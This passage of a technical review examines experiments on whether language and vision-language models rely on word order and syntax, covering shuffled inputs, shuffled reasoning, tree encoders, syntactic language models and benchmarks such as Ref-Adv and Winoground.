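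Five native speakers per language checked the candidates. The researchers removed any expression that had competing standard forms or whose characters could be rearranged into another standard expression. The filter missed the paper's main example, "topple state topple city" (said of a great beauty), which is also common in Chinese with "state" and "city" exchanged. Each expression has 23 possible rearrangements, for a total of 81,489 inputs.

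The researchers tested twelve models between October 2025 and January 2026, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. With the basic prompt, the models restored between 12.2% and 31.1% of the inputs. The table compares the models' average score with people's scores on a sample of the same inputs.

| | Twelve models, average | People |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 25.2% | 88.6% |
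| Traditional Chinese | 20.3% | 84.1% |
| Japanese | 19.7% | 72.8% |
| Korean | 5.7% | 46.5% |

Korean letters represent sounds, so a written syllable reveals less about meaning than a Chinese character does. This may explain why both people and models did worst on Korean.

The prompt also seems to have lowered the models' scores. According to the paper, the models had to give both the restored expression and its meaning, but in the basic prompt printed there, the researchers asked only for the meaning. When they asked only for the restored expression, on 200 inputs, the success rate was 43.5%, compared with an average of 21.0% in the main test. A step-by-step prompt with an instruction to reconstruct the order raised the average to 31.2%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 20.1% to 62.2%. Part of that gain may come from a clearer request.

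The paper mainly concludes that models often recover the meaning of an expression without recovering its order. The scores only partly support this, because the models explained scrambled expressions much less well than intact ones. Their explanations averaged 0.83 on an automatic quality measure for intact inputs and 0.46 for scrambled ones. In a separate check of this measure, correct explanations averaged 0.82 and overly literal ones 0.44. The researchers also estimated that 31.5% of all outputs were literal readings of the characters, such as taking "topple state topple city" to be about military defeat.

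An average of 0.46 could come from a mix of good and bad explanations, so some models may well have correctly explained expressions they could not restore. The paper does not report how often models gave the right meaning but the wrong order, a count that would show whether this happened.

Models also did better on familiar expressions. They restored about 30% of the most frequent expressions and 10% of the rarest, and they did worse on invented expressions than on real ones (16.8% against 30.4%). Restoring an idiom partly depends on recalling a stored phrase, so OrderProbe is a limited test of whether a model can rebuild an unfamiliar sentence from its grammar.

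### Shuffling a model's written reasoning

Chen and colleagues shuffled the reasoning that models had written, then made each model answer by completing a phrase such as "Thus, the answer is" so that it could not start reasoning again. Without any reasoning to read, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46.3% of the mathematics problems when it could write at length, but none when it had to answer at once.

Chen and colleagues used 30 mathematics problems from AIME 2025, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each problem had ten pieces of reasoning. The table shows five ways of shuffling the reasoning, followed by three baselines.

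| Reasoning given to the model | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78.00% | 91.33% | 88.67% |
| Lines shuffled | 78.00% | 90.94% | 89.67% |
| Words shuffled within each line | 72.00% | 90.60% | 90.33% |
| Lines shuffled, and words within them | 72.67% | 82.07% | 89.67% |
| All words shuffled | 77.67% | 62.21% | 89.67% |
| All tokens shuffled | 1.33% | 3.33% | 16.33% |
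| No reasoning | 0.00% | 4.00% | 0.00% |
| Random words from the same reasoning | 0.00% | 3.33% | 2.67% |
| Random tokens | 0.00% | 12.54% | 0.00% |

Shuffling the lines had no clear effect on any of the models. Shuffling all the words did not measurably harm OLMo or DeepSeek, but it removed a third of the benefit GPT-OSS got from the reasoning (a normalised drop of 0.33). The baselines show that the models could not have guessed the answers without the reasoning, either from the question alone or from a similar mix of words.

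Shuffling lines lowered scores on the programming problems by 9.6 points for OLMo, 6.9 for GPT-OSS and 2.5 for DeepSeek, although the paper states that the drop is less than half a percentage point across all models and subjects. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, shuffling all the words gave normalised drops of 0.45 for OLMo, 0.58 for GPT-OSS and 0.29 for DeepSeek. The near-perfect scores with shuffled words are therefore specific to the mathematics problems.

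A likely reason is that shuffling whole words leaves the answer, a single number, visible. In the paper's example, the answer is 70, and that number appears seven times in the reasoning. A model may only have to pick it out, which it can do without using grammar or putting the argument back in order.

To control for this, Chen and colleagues masked every occurrence of the correct answer in GPT-OSS's reasoning. Accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3%, and to 71.3% when they also shuffled the lines. Line order therefore matters little even when the answer is hidden, though a model given "21+49 =" has only one easy step left. They did not combine masking with word shuffling, so the high scores with shuffled words lack this control, and they did not mask the answers for OLMo and DeepSeek.

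They also inserted a false answer, 123, up to three times as often as the true one. This did not lower GPT-OSS's accuracy when the words were shuffled, so the model was not simply giving the answer that appeared most often. It may have detected that 123 was unrelated to the rest of the calculation.

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, ran similar tests on newer models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Neither study covers the strongest commercial models of late 2026. One model wrote the reasoning, and the same model or another used it to answer the question. The table gives results for one pairing on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, and on MATH-Hard, which has mathematics problems without answer options.

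| Reasoning given to the model | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 84.2% | 72.3% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Groups of three words shuffled | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| No reasoning | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Shuffling the sentences again made little difference, but shuffling the words mattered more than it had on AIME. The normalised drops for shuffling all the words are 0.43 on MMLU-Pro and 0.59 on MATH-Hard. The studies used different models and different types of answer. A MATH-Hard answer can be a formula, which may be harder to recognise among shuffled words than the whole numbers used in AIME.

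Wang and Wei also deleted the sentences that stated the answer. This lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by at most about half a percentage point, whether the remaining sentences were in order or shuffled. Wikipedia passages on the same topic as the question, and about as long as the reasoning, gave almost no benefit. The models were therefore using more than an explicit statement of the answer or a general reminder of the topic. Much of the useful information seems to be in short phrases, since keeping groups of three words together recovered more than half of the loss on both tests.

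### Producing reasoning and reading off an answer

In both studies, a model had already solved the problem from an ordered question and written out its reasoning in order. The shuffling came afterwards, so the results concern only what a model needs to find an answer in existing reasoning. GPT-OSS hardly needed the question at that stage, since it still gave the right answer 89.3% of the time when Chen and colleagues deleted the question and left the reasoning intact.

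Word order appears to matter more in the question than in the reasoning. When Wang and Wei shuffled the question instead, the models needed much longer stretches of ordered text to regain half of their lost performance. But these models were answering directly, so the result does not show how well they could have reasoned from a shuffled question.

Mehrafarin and colleagues came closer to testing that, because their models wrote a deduction from the shuffled facts before choosing an answer. But the question stayed in order, and the deduction took only one step. A stronger test would shuffle the words of hard problems, let the model reason at length, and check whether it mainly solves the problems whose wording it can restore.

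## Removing the structure from the model instead of the text

A model that answers correctly from shuffled text may have restored the word order first, and a model that fails may do so partly because the input is unusual. Some systems receive a sentence's structure separately from its words, usually as a parse tree, which shows how the words group into phrases. An experimenter can then replace the tree and leave the sentence intact. If the system does equally well with a tree that ignores grammar, it did not need the grammatical information in the parse.

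### How a tree-structured encoder works

Tai, Socher and Manning (2015), in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, introduced the Tree-LSTM, which uses a tree as a plan for combining word vectors. In the version for binary trees, the network merges two neighbouring vectors into one, then merges the results, until a single vector represents the whole sentence. Another network then answers from that vector. Each merge follows the same formula:

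new memory = f₁ × left memory + f₂ × right memory + i × new content

The network calculates the new content from the two parts. It also calculates f₁, f₂ and i, which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much to keep of each part and of the new content. For example, if the left part is a noun phrase and the right part is a verb phrase, the network can learn to keep little of the noun phrase and most of the verb phrase.

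On film reviews with five grades of sentiment, a Tree-LSTM with real parses scored 51.0%, compared with 46.4% for an ordinary LSTM and 49.1% for one that reads in both directions. But a parse tree differs from a plain sequence in its shape as well as its grammar, and either might explain the gain. Testing trees with other shapes can help to separate the two effects.

The table shows four trees for "the dog chased a cat into my kitchen". The real parse contains six phrases smaller than the sentence, such as "a cat" and "into my kitchen", and the third column counts how many of them each tree keeps. The last three columns count the merges between a word and the final vector.

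| Tree | Grouping | Real phrases kept | "dog" | "kitchen" | Average word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real parse | ((the dog) ((chased (a cat)) (into (my kitchen)))) | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3.3 |
| Balanced | (((the dog) (chased a)) ((cat into) (my kitchen))) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Left-branching | (((((((the dog) chased) a) cat) into) my) kitchen) | 1 | 7 | 1 | 4.4 |
| Right-branching | (the (dog (chased (a (cat (into (my kitchen))))))) | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4.4 |

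The balanced tree halves the sentence repeatedly and so treats "cat into" as a phrase. The left-branching tree adds one word at a time, as an ordinary LSTM does. The last three trees depend only on the number of words. Replacing the parse removes only the grouping. All of the trees keep the words in order, and the network treats left and right parts differently, so it can still learn that the dog did the chasing.

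### Trees without grammar on ten tasks

In *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained encoders with each kind of tree on ten tasks and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives six of the tasks. In the versions shown, an LSTM first reads the sentence in both directions, so each word's vector reflects its context before the merging starts. The last two rows are BLEU scores and the others are accuracies.

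| Task | Real parse | Balanced | Left-branching | Right-branching | LSTM without a tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a product review favourable? | 88.0 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 87.9 | 87.8 |
| How are two marked nouns related? | 68.6 | 69.6 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 67.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 82.8 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| What kind of conjunction links two sentences? | 53.4 | 54.0 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 53.3 |
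| Translate English into Chinese | 22.2 | 22.3 | 21.6 | 23.1 | 21.3 |
| Reproduce the sentence from its vector | 72.9 | 76.0 | 72.9 | 80.4 | 67.0 |

Across the ten tasks, the balanced tree beat the real parse on seven, tied on one and fell 0.2 points behind on two. Most of the differences were tiny. On the four classification tasks in the table, the parse added at most 1.2 points to an LSTM with no tree, so a false tree that added nothing would have scored only slightly lower than the parse. Trees gave larger gains in reproducing a sentence, and the trees without grammar gave the largest.

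Shi and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the important words and the final vector. When a network writes a sentence from left to right, the first words matter most, because an early mistake affects the rest of the sentence. A right-branching tree puts those words closest to the final vector. In a balanced tree, all the words are a similar, short distance from it, so the network can more easily learn which ones matter.

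To test the second idea, they generated random trees ranging from left-branching to balanced. Performance generally rose as the trees became shallower. They ran this test only on three tasks where the balanced tree had already done much better than the LSTM, so it may exaggerate the benefit of shallow trees. Average depth can't be the whole explanation either, since left- and right-branching trees are equally deep but scored 72.9 and 80.4 on reproducing sentences.

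The experiments did not compare trees of equal depth that differed only in how well they matched the grammar, so the grouping in a real parse might be useful, but not enough to make up for the extra merges. The balanced tree is a cleaner comparison than the right-branching tree, which still reflects some syntax because English phrases tend to branch to the right. The right-branching tree in the example keeps half of the real phrases.

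Each kind of tree had its own trained encoder, so the results have the same limits as those from train-and-test corruption. An encoder trained on real parses may still depend on those parses.

### Models that learn their own trees

If real parses are not the best trees for a task, a model might find better ones. In latent tree learning, a model chooses its own tree for each sentence, and its only training signal is whether its final answers are right. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, examined the trees that two such models produced after training on SNLI and MNLI.

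The first model, ST-Gumbel, scores every pair of neighbours, merges the best pair and repeats. Its accuracy on MNLI was 69.5%, compared with 69.1% for an LSTM and 68.1% for a similar model that had learned to parse from real trees. Another encoder, which took its trees as input, scored 68.2% with real parses, 68.2% with balanced trees and 68.0% with random ones. Real parses had a larger advantage when the word vectors did not reflect context, scoring 67.6% against 66.5% for balanced trees and 66.2% for random ones. Contextual word vectors therefore seem to supply some of the information that is missing when the tree is not a real parse.

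ST-Gumbel's trees did not resemble standard grammar. On newspaper sentences with hand-made parses, they scored 19.0 out of 100 (F1) for agreement with the parses, slightly below the 21.3 for random trees. The similar model trained on real parses scored 54.3. ST-Gumbel merged the first two words of a sentence 77.4% of the time, which produced phrases such as "Kings frequently". Separate training runs also produced quite different trees, with an average agreement of 49.9, compared with 32.6 for random trees.

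The second model, RL-SPINN, was much more consistent, but only because it had learned to build left-branching trees for almost every sentence. This in effect made it an ordinary sequential network.

Williams and colleagues suggest that ST-Gumbel benefits from shallow trees. In its trees, words were on average 4.1 merges from the final vector, compared with 3.9 in balanced trees and 5.7 in real parses. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' explanation. It also resembles the 2018 result for CMN, which often found the right targets but seldom the right supporting objects.

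These models might have failed to find standard grammar because it does not help with the task, or because they cannot learn trees even when trees are essential. *ListOps* (2018) tested the second possibility with nested arithmetic such as [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7] 0]. The inner brackets give 4, and the largest of 2, 9, 4 and 0 is 9. A system needs the right grouping to solve such problems reliably, yet neither latent tree model learned it. A later model, from *Ordered Memory* (2019), found the correct trees and solved 99.9% of the problems, so the grouping was learnable. ST-Gumbel's strange trees are therefore weak evidence about whether understanding sentences requires grammar, but better evidence that a model can use trees without using syntax.

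### Language models with real and false brackets

Real parses mattered much more in an experiment on syntactic language models, which predict brackets as well as words. Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models on news articles with the brackets written into the text. One sentence becomes "( Write ( an essay ) quickly )" with real brackets and "( ( ( Write an ) essay ) quickly )" with left-branching brackets.

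They measured perplexity, where lower is better, and scores on a set of syntactic generalisation tests, which check whether a model assigns lower probability to particular words where the grammar makes them unexpected.

| Brackets in the text | Perplexity | Syntactic score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.31 | 64.1 |
| Real parse | 19.97 | 73.1 |
| Left-branching | 21.93 | 54.2 |
| Right-branching | 21.22 | 42.5 |

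The perplexities of the three bracketed models are upper bounds, because an exact calculation would add up the probabilities of every possible tree for a sentence, and Zhao and colleagues used at most 300. The table therefore can't show whether adding real brackets makes the words harder to predict.

False brackets lowered the syntactic score by 18.9 and 30.6 points, while real brackets had added only 9.0. The normalised drops are therefore 2.1 and 3.4, which means false brackets were worse than no brackets. The right-branching score is more reliable than the left-branching one. The procedure for the syntactic tests normally allowed at most three opening brackets in a row, and a left-branching tree for eight words starts with seven. If that limit also applied here, the left-branching model could not build its own trees for most sentences.

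*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (Gao, Wang and Ding, 2026) supplied parse trees to Qwen-2.5-7B through an added component and found an even greater imbalance. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability, the model scored 83.1% with real trees, 80.9% after similar training without trees, 74.4% with random trees and 60.6% with permuted ones. Permuting the trees lowered the score by ten times as much as real trees had raised it. Gao and colleagues treat the falls as evidence that coherent structure produced the gains, but the gain over the model without trees is a better measure of how useful the parses are.

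### Why the results differ

Differences between the tasks explain much of the contrast with the 2018 results. The words in most reviews and sentence pairs provide enough clues to classify them, so grouping the words better can add little to accuracy. Tests of syntactic generalisation, however, use sentences chosen because their grammar matters.

In training, a Tree-LSTM also only has to produce a useful vector by following the tree it is given, whereas a syntactic language model has to predict the brackets. Training on real brackets therefore teaches the language model which words belong together, while training on false ones teaches it a rule unrelated to grammar.

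A larger study from the same group, *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), lets us compare several measures on the same models. The researchers kept the words in order but shuffled the labelled brackets among them. They also trained a model with a meaningless "pause" token after each word, because extra tokens give a model more computation whether or not they carry structure. The table shows results for models with about 100 million parameters.

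| Extra tokens | BLiMP | Syntactic generalisation | BoolQ | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 69.8 | 66.7 | 22.0 |
| Real brackets | 81.0 | 81.4 | 68.1 | 22.8 |
| Shuffled brackets | 67.8 | 76.6 | 68.1 | 21.6 |
| One pause per word | 70.9 | 75.1 | 62.0 | 22.4 |

Shuffling the brackets removed the whole gain on BLiMP but made no difference on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions. An experimenter who used only BLiMP could have concluded that the structure was essential, and one who used only BoolQ that it was irrelevant. On syntactic generalisation, which tests syntax as BLiMP does, more than half of the gain survived the shuffling, and pause tokens alone produced nearly half of the gain.

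At one billion parameters, with a larger and more varied training set, the best model with brackets averaged 55.9% on eleven ordinary tasks, compared with 55.8% for a model with two pauses per word and 53.2% for one with no extra tokens. The bracketed model still scored slightly higher than the one with pauses on BLiMP (81.0 against 80.4) and on syntactic generalisation (89.0 against 86.6). Wang and colleagues therefore found that, at this scale, the grammar in the brackets gave little benefit on ordinary tasks beyond what extra computation could provide.

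### Baselines that cannot represent syntax

The pause tokens control for extra computation. A result credited to syntax needs a structure-blind baseline instead. Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, used such a baseline to check a 2019 experiment by Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen.

The original experiment borrowed the idea of priming from psychology. After reading several sentences with one structure, people find that structure easier to process. Prasad and colleagues trained LSTMs briefly on 20 sentences of one type and measured how far the surprisal of new sentences fell. They compared seven types, including these two:

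- The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers.
- The baker that baked the cake impressed the customers.

The cake is the object of "baked" in the first sentence, and the baker is the subject of "baked" in the second. Surprisal fell more for new sentences of the same type as the training sentences than for other types, although the new sentences shared few words with the training ones. Prasad and colleagues took this as evidence that the LSTMs represented abstract syntax.

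Kodner and Gupta repeated the experiment with two baselines. One was an n-gram model, which predicts each word from at most the three before it and cannot represent phrases. The other was the original LSTM with the words of the 20 priming sentences scrambled. For each baseline, the fall was larger for sentences of the same type in six of the seven cases.

Both had cues other than syntax. The words "that the" occur together in the first example above but not in the second, and an n-gram model can learn this. The scrambled sentences lack that cue, but their words still resemble those of the test sentences because the researchers chose words that made sense in each structure. Verbs that suit one type of sentence tend to occur in similar contexts elsewhere.

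The baselines' effects were smaller than the original ones, and much smaller for the n-gram model. When Kodner and Gupta grouped the types into relative clauses, like the two examples, and sentences joined by "and", each baseline showed the expected pattern for only one group. They suspect that the original LSTMs combined both kinds of cue, which would explain the larger effects, but they did not test a baseline that had both. The scrambled-input LSTM had also learned from ordinary text before the priming, so scrambling removed the structure only from its priming sentences. Their main objection still holds, because the original experiment counted any significant difference as a success and an n-gram model meets that standard.

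Similar problems affect tests that look inside a model. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) used small trained classifiers, called probes, to recover syntax from models' internal representations. The syntactic probes' performance generally predicted the models' BLiMP scores poorly. Yet the performance of a control probe, trained on a task unrelated to grammar, correlated strongly with the scores for irregular word forms.

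### An eightfold rise in perplexity

Baselines are just as necessary when shuffling has a large effect. In *Placement Is Free, Composition Is Not*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured the perplexity of a 6.6-billion-parameter language model on a Korean sentence. It was 5.4 for the original, 41.3 with the words scrambled and 2,233.4 for random tokens. They infer that the model represents the structure of Korean and captures its "grammatical organization".

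The result rules out a model that uses only word frequencies, because such a model would give both versions of the sentence the same perplexity. But a model that uses only pairs of adjacent words would also show a rise. Suppose that such a model gives a probability of 1/5 to any word that often follows the one before it, and 1/50 to any other word. A ten-word sentence made up only of familiar pairs then has a perplexity of 5. A random shuffle typically leaves about one familiar pair together, so the perplexity becomes 5^0.1 × 50^0.9, or about 40. With these invented probabilities, perplexity rises eightfold even though the model uses no information about phrases, subjects or objects.

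The rise also looks smaller when measured as average log loss, which went from 1.69 to 3.72. Random tokens give 7.71, so scrambling raised the loss about a third of the way to that level. Some of that increase may come from scrambled text being unfamiliar to the model. Korean also marks subjects and objects with particles attached to the nouns, so, as in Czech, moving the words may not hide who did what. The researchers tested only one sentence, so the size of the rise may depend heavily on which sentence and shuffle they used.

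The experiment lacks a comparison with an n-gram model trained on the same Korean text and tested on the same sentences, each shuffled in many different ways. If shuffling raised the n-gram model's log loss by a similar amount, the experiment would provide no evidence that the larger model uses grammar. If the larger model's loss rose much more, it would be using something beyond neighbouring words, though that might still be a looser pattern than syntax. A stricter test would use only rearrangements to which the n-gram model assigns the same probability as the original sentence. If the larger model still assigned the original a higher probability, broken word pairs could not explain the difference.

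## Test items in which word order decides the answer

The experiments described so far damage the text or replace a parse, and it is hard to tell why a score fell or stayed the same. Another kind of test leaves the text intact and uses items in which the same words in a different order require a different answer. For example, "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" are both grammatical but describe different scenes. A model that ignores word order can be right about only one of them, and restoring the usual order doesn't help, because both orders are usual.

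Scoring such items in pairs is stricter than scoring them individually. A model that ignores word order gets half of the items right but none of the pairs. A model that guesses between two answers also gets half of the items right, and a quarter of the pairs.

### Rewriting an expression to change its target

Akula and colleagues built such a test for referring expressions. They first looked for the RefCOCOg expressions whose words alone do not identify the target. They shuffled the words of all 9,602 test expressions and showed each one with its photograph to five online workers, who chose among the marked boxes. An item counted as solved if at least three workers chose the right box. The 8,034 solved items (83.7%) became Ref-Easy, and the other 1,568 became Ref-Hard.

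The words alone probably settle somewhat fewer than 83.7% of the items. If the words leave two objects equally likely and all five workers guess, at least three will be right half of the time. In the extreme case, if the words settle 67.4% of the items and all workers guess between two objects on the rest, half of the remaining 32.6% would count as solved, which again gives 83.7%. About one Ref-Easy item in five would then need word order. People can also unscramble a short phrase in their heads, so a model that lacks this skill may need the original order even where people do not.

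Akula and colleagues then collected new expressions for the Ref-Hard photographs. For each item, they picked the object that workers had most often confused with the target. Three workers each described that object while keeping most of the original content words. For example, "the blue bike behind the red car" became "the red car behind the blue bike". Three other workers then tried to find the object, and an expression stayed in the dataset only if at least two succeeded. This produced the 3,704 expressions of Ref-Adv (2020). With the words in order, people found 98% of the targets in a sample of 100 Ref-Easy items, 95% in Ref-Hard and 96% in Ref-Adv, so the new expressions are about as clear as the old ones.

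The table gives the accuracy of four systems trained on normal RefCOCOg text. GroundNet and CMN are the systems from 2018, and MattNet is a more flexible successor to CMN. ViLBERT is a transformer pretrained on image-caption pairs, with no separate parts for subjects and relations.

| | Whole test set | Ref-Easy | Ref-Hard | Ref-Adv (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundNet | 65.80% | 67.11% | 54.47% | 42.90% |
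| CMN | 69.40% | 69.55% | 68.63% | 49.50% |
| MattNet | 78.51% | 80.96% | 65.94% | 54.64% |
| ViLBERT | 83.63% | 85.93% | 72.00% | 70.90% |

CMN's accuracy fell by 19 points on the rewritten expressions, although it had scored almost the same on Ref-Hard as on Ref-Easy. Those two similar scores alone might suggest that CMN uses word order well, since people could not solve the Ref-Hard items without word order.

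The likely reason is that Ref-Hard is hard for people who have only the shuffled words and the photograph, while CMN can also use what it learned from the training set, such as which kinds of object tend to be targets. For example, a system that has learned to prefer chairs to purses can answer another Ref-Hard item, "a chair with a purse hanging from it", correctly whatever the order of the words. The same preference gives the wrong answer for the rewritten version, "the purse which is hanging from a chair". A hard subset of an old dataset keeps that dataset's regularities, so testing on it can miss a failure that new expressions for the same photographs reveal.

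The drop in CMN's score is not an exact measure of how much it ignores word order, because the new targets may also be of kinds that were seldom targets in training. Adding a system's scores on Ref-Hard and Ref-Adv gives a rough check on whether it responds to the rewriting at all. A system that always chose the same box before and after the rewriting would be right at most once for each original and its rewritten version, so its two scores could not add up to more than 100%, provided that each original had the same number of rewritten versions. The sums are 97% for GroundNet, 118% for CMN, 121% for MattNet and 143% for ViLBERT, so CMN must have changed its choice for some photographs.

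Even that doesn't necessarily mean CMN used word order, since some rewritten expressions contain different words. "A giraffe eating leaves off the tree" became "the giraffe that is not eating leaves off the tree", and a bag-of-words model could detect the added "not". Other pairs do require word order but little grammar. A system that always chose the object named first would get both versions of the bike expression right without understanding "behind". None of the four systems is a baseline that ignores structure, so the results don't show how well such shortcuts would perform. A version of CMN trained on shuffled text, like the one from 2018, would have been a useful addition to the comparison.

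ViLBERT lost only 1.1 points between Ref-Hard and Ref-Adv, although it was the only one of the four models without built-in linguistic structure. GroundNet, which follows a parser's output, did worst. Designing a system around subjects and relations evidently did not make it use them, and a general network with more varied training came closer to using them.

Akula and colleagues also tried to make ViLBERT more sensitive to structure. One method trained it to give mismatched expressions and boxes lower scores than matching ones. The better version raised accuracy on Ref-Adv from 70.90% to 73.35% but lowered it on Ref-Hard from 72.00% to 70.46%. They suggest that the model lost some biases that the training and test sets share, which one would also expect from CMN's results. Training ViLBERT at the same time on questions about relations, such as whether a boy in a red hat is standing next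 to a yellow bus, raised accuracy to 73.92% on Ref-Adv and 73.79% on Ref-Hard.

### A newer benchmark with the same name

Dong and colleagues built Ref-Adv (2026) for multimodal language models, which score around 90% on RefCOCOg. They looked for photographs in which a short description would fit several objects, rather than rewriting old expressions. They then looked for descriptions that contained only the words needed to identify the intended object.

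The researchers started with photographs from COCO and OpenImages that show at least three objects of the same category. GPT-4o picked the two most similar objects, one as the target and the other as a "hard distractor" that fits part of the description. It listed what set this pair apart from the other objects and what distinguished the two from each other. From these features it wrote an expression that either described the target or denied something true of the distractor. When first asked to write the expression in a single step, GPT-4o had kept adding redundant details. People also wrote some of the expressions. Three annotators checked every item, and the researchers kept only those that all three judged correct and unambiguous. Only 18.7% of the machine-written expressions passed.

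The 5,000 targets have an average of 4.01 competitors of the same category, compared with 1.64 in RefCOCOg. The expressions are longer (11.5 words against 8.4), and 21% contain an explicit negation, compared with 1.4%.

To estimate how well models can score from the photographs alone, Dong and colleagues replaced every expression with "the one", as they had for RefCOCOg. Models scored between 21% and 23%, compared with 38% on RefCOCOg. Picking at random among five objects of the right category would give 20%, so the photographs seem to provide little information about the answer beyond its category.

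They then shuffled the words at test time. Using "the one" as the no-text condition, the normalised drops are as follows.

| | Full | Shuffled | "The one" | Drop in points | Normalised drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3-14B, RefCOCOg | 88.5% | 74.9% | 38.2% | 13.6 | 0.27 |
| InternVL-3-14B, Ref-Adv | 52.3% | 38.6% | 22.8% | 13.7 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, RefCOCOg | 89.9% | 75.3% | 38.3% | 14.6 | 0.28 |
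| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Ref-Adv | 58.3% | 41.5% | 21.4% | 16.8 | 0.46 |

Word order matters more to InternVL and Qwen on Ref-Adv than on RefCOCOg. Shuffling the words lowered InternVL's accuracy by almost the same number of points on both benchmarks, but the expressions add only 29.5 points to its accuracy on Ref-Adv, compared with 50.3 on RefCOCOg. The loss is therefore 46% of the benefit on Ref-Adv and 27% on RefCOCOg. For Qwen, the shares are 46% and 28%.

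Length may explain some of this, since a longer expression has more possible orders and is harder to restore. More than half of the benefit also remains after shuffling, so for many Ref-Adv items the words must be enough without their order. This is unsurprising, because Dong and colleagues chose the items for their similar objects and economical wording, and did not require that another order of the same words describe something else. They nevertheless conclude that Ref-Adv requires a model to understand the text and follow it exactly.

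The difference between InternVL's 0.27 on RefCOCOg and CMN's 0.10 in the 2018 experiments doesn't show that newer models rely more on word order. CMN was trained on shuffled text, while InternVL was given it only in the test, where unfamiliar input may add to the loss. The floors differ too, because CMN's comes from a network trained without text and InternVL's from a normally trained model given an uninformative phrase. CMN also chose among ready-made boxes, while InternVL had to draw its own. The comparison between RefCOCOg and Ref-Adv avoids these problems, since the model and the procedure are the same.

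A further test deleted one descriptor from each expression. A language model listed the descriptors, one was chosen at random, and the language model rewrote the expression without it. InternVL lost 4.7 points on RefCOCOg and 7.1 on Ref-Adv, or 9% and 24% of what the expression adds to its score. Dong and colleagues take the larger loss as a sign that Ref-Adv has fewer redundant details. The loss is still smaller than one might expect if every detail were necessary. Some details may still be redundant, or the model may not have been using them. The second explanation is plausible because the model gets barely half of the full expressions right. If it can narrow the choice to the target and the hard distractor but can't tell them apart, removing the detail that separates them will make no difference.

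Models usually scored higher when they reasoned before answering. On the full benchmark, GPT-4o rose from 52.3% to 63.7%, the best result there, though it chose among numbered regions that another program had marked. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 59.1%. On a public subset of 1,142 items, the largest Qwen3.5 model scored highest, at 68.0%. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 47.2% in its ordinary version and 59.5% when trained to reason at length. These results do not include the strongest models of late 2026. The scores also depend on several abilities, because a model can fail an item by misreading the sentence or by misjudging the picture.

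### Matching captions to images

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, held the words fixed much more strictly. Each of their 400 items has two images and two captions made of the same words, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and a second caption that puts the cart in the tree. Four experts wrote the captions and found the photographs. A model gives each of the four combinations of image and caption a score for how well they match, from which the researchers calculate three results:

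- The text score counts items for which each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other one.
- The image score counts items for which each caption scores higher with its own image.
- The group score counts items that pass both tests.

Random scores pass the text and image tests 25% of the time each. To pass the group test, the two correct combinations must have the two highest of the four scores. Only one of the six possible pairs is correct, so random scores pass 1/6 of the time, or 16.67%.

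A model that ignored word order would give both captions the same score with any image. Since ties don't count as correct, it would score zero. A model that always preferred the more ordinary caption would also fail, because each caption is correct for one of the two images.

In the 2022 tests, people had a group score of 85.5%, while all the models scored below chance, the best at 14.5%. CLIP, a widely used model that turns an image and a caption into one vector each and compares the two, scored 8.0%. Newer models do far better. Bhattacharya (2026) compared four of them in *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*, then repeated the test with each caption's subject and object swapped.

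| | Text | Image | Group | Group, subject and object exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.8% | 11.3% | 9.0% | 7.5% |
| BLIP | 48.5% | 24.0% | 20.0% | 15.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.3% | 36.8% | 27.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 74.5% | 72.0% | 62.8% | 43.0% |

Bhattacharya gives 6.3% as chance for the group score, calculated as 25% of 25%. This is wrong because the text and image tests use the same four numbers, so they aren't independent. The error makes CLIP's score of 9.0% look better than chance when it is worse.

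In the last column, a fall is the desirable result. The images and expected matches stayed the same, so a model that used the roles correctly should fail wherever the exchange reverses the meaning. Qwen lost 19.8 points and CLIP only 1.5, which fits the view that Qwen uses roles and CLIP hardly does. But CLIP was already below chance, so its score had little room to fall. The exchange also makes some captions nonsensical and leaves the deciding difference in others unchanged, so Qwen's remaining 43.0% doesn't measure how often it ignores roles.

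A low group score can also have a cause unrelated to word order. Here are four invented match scores for one item:

| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Image B | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other caption, so the item passes the text test. But image B scores higher than image A with both captions, perhaps because it shows the objects more clearly. Caption A therefore scores higher with image B than with its own image, and the item fails the image and group tests.

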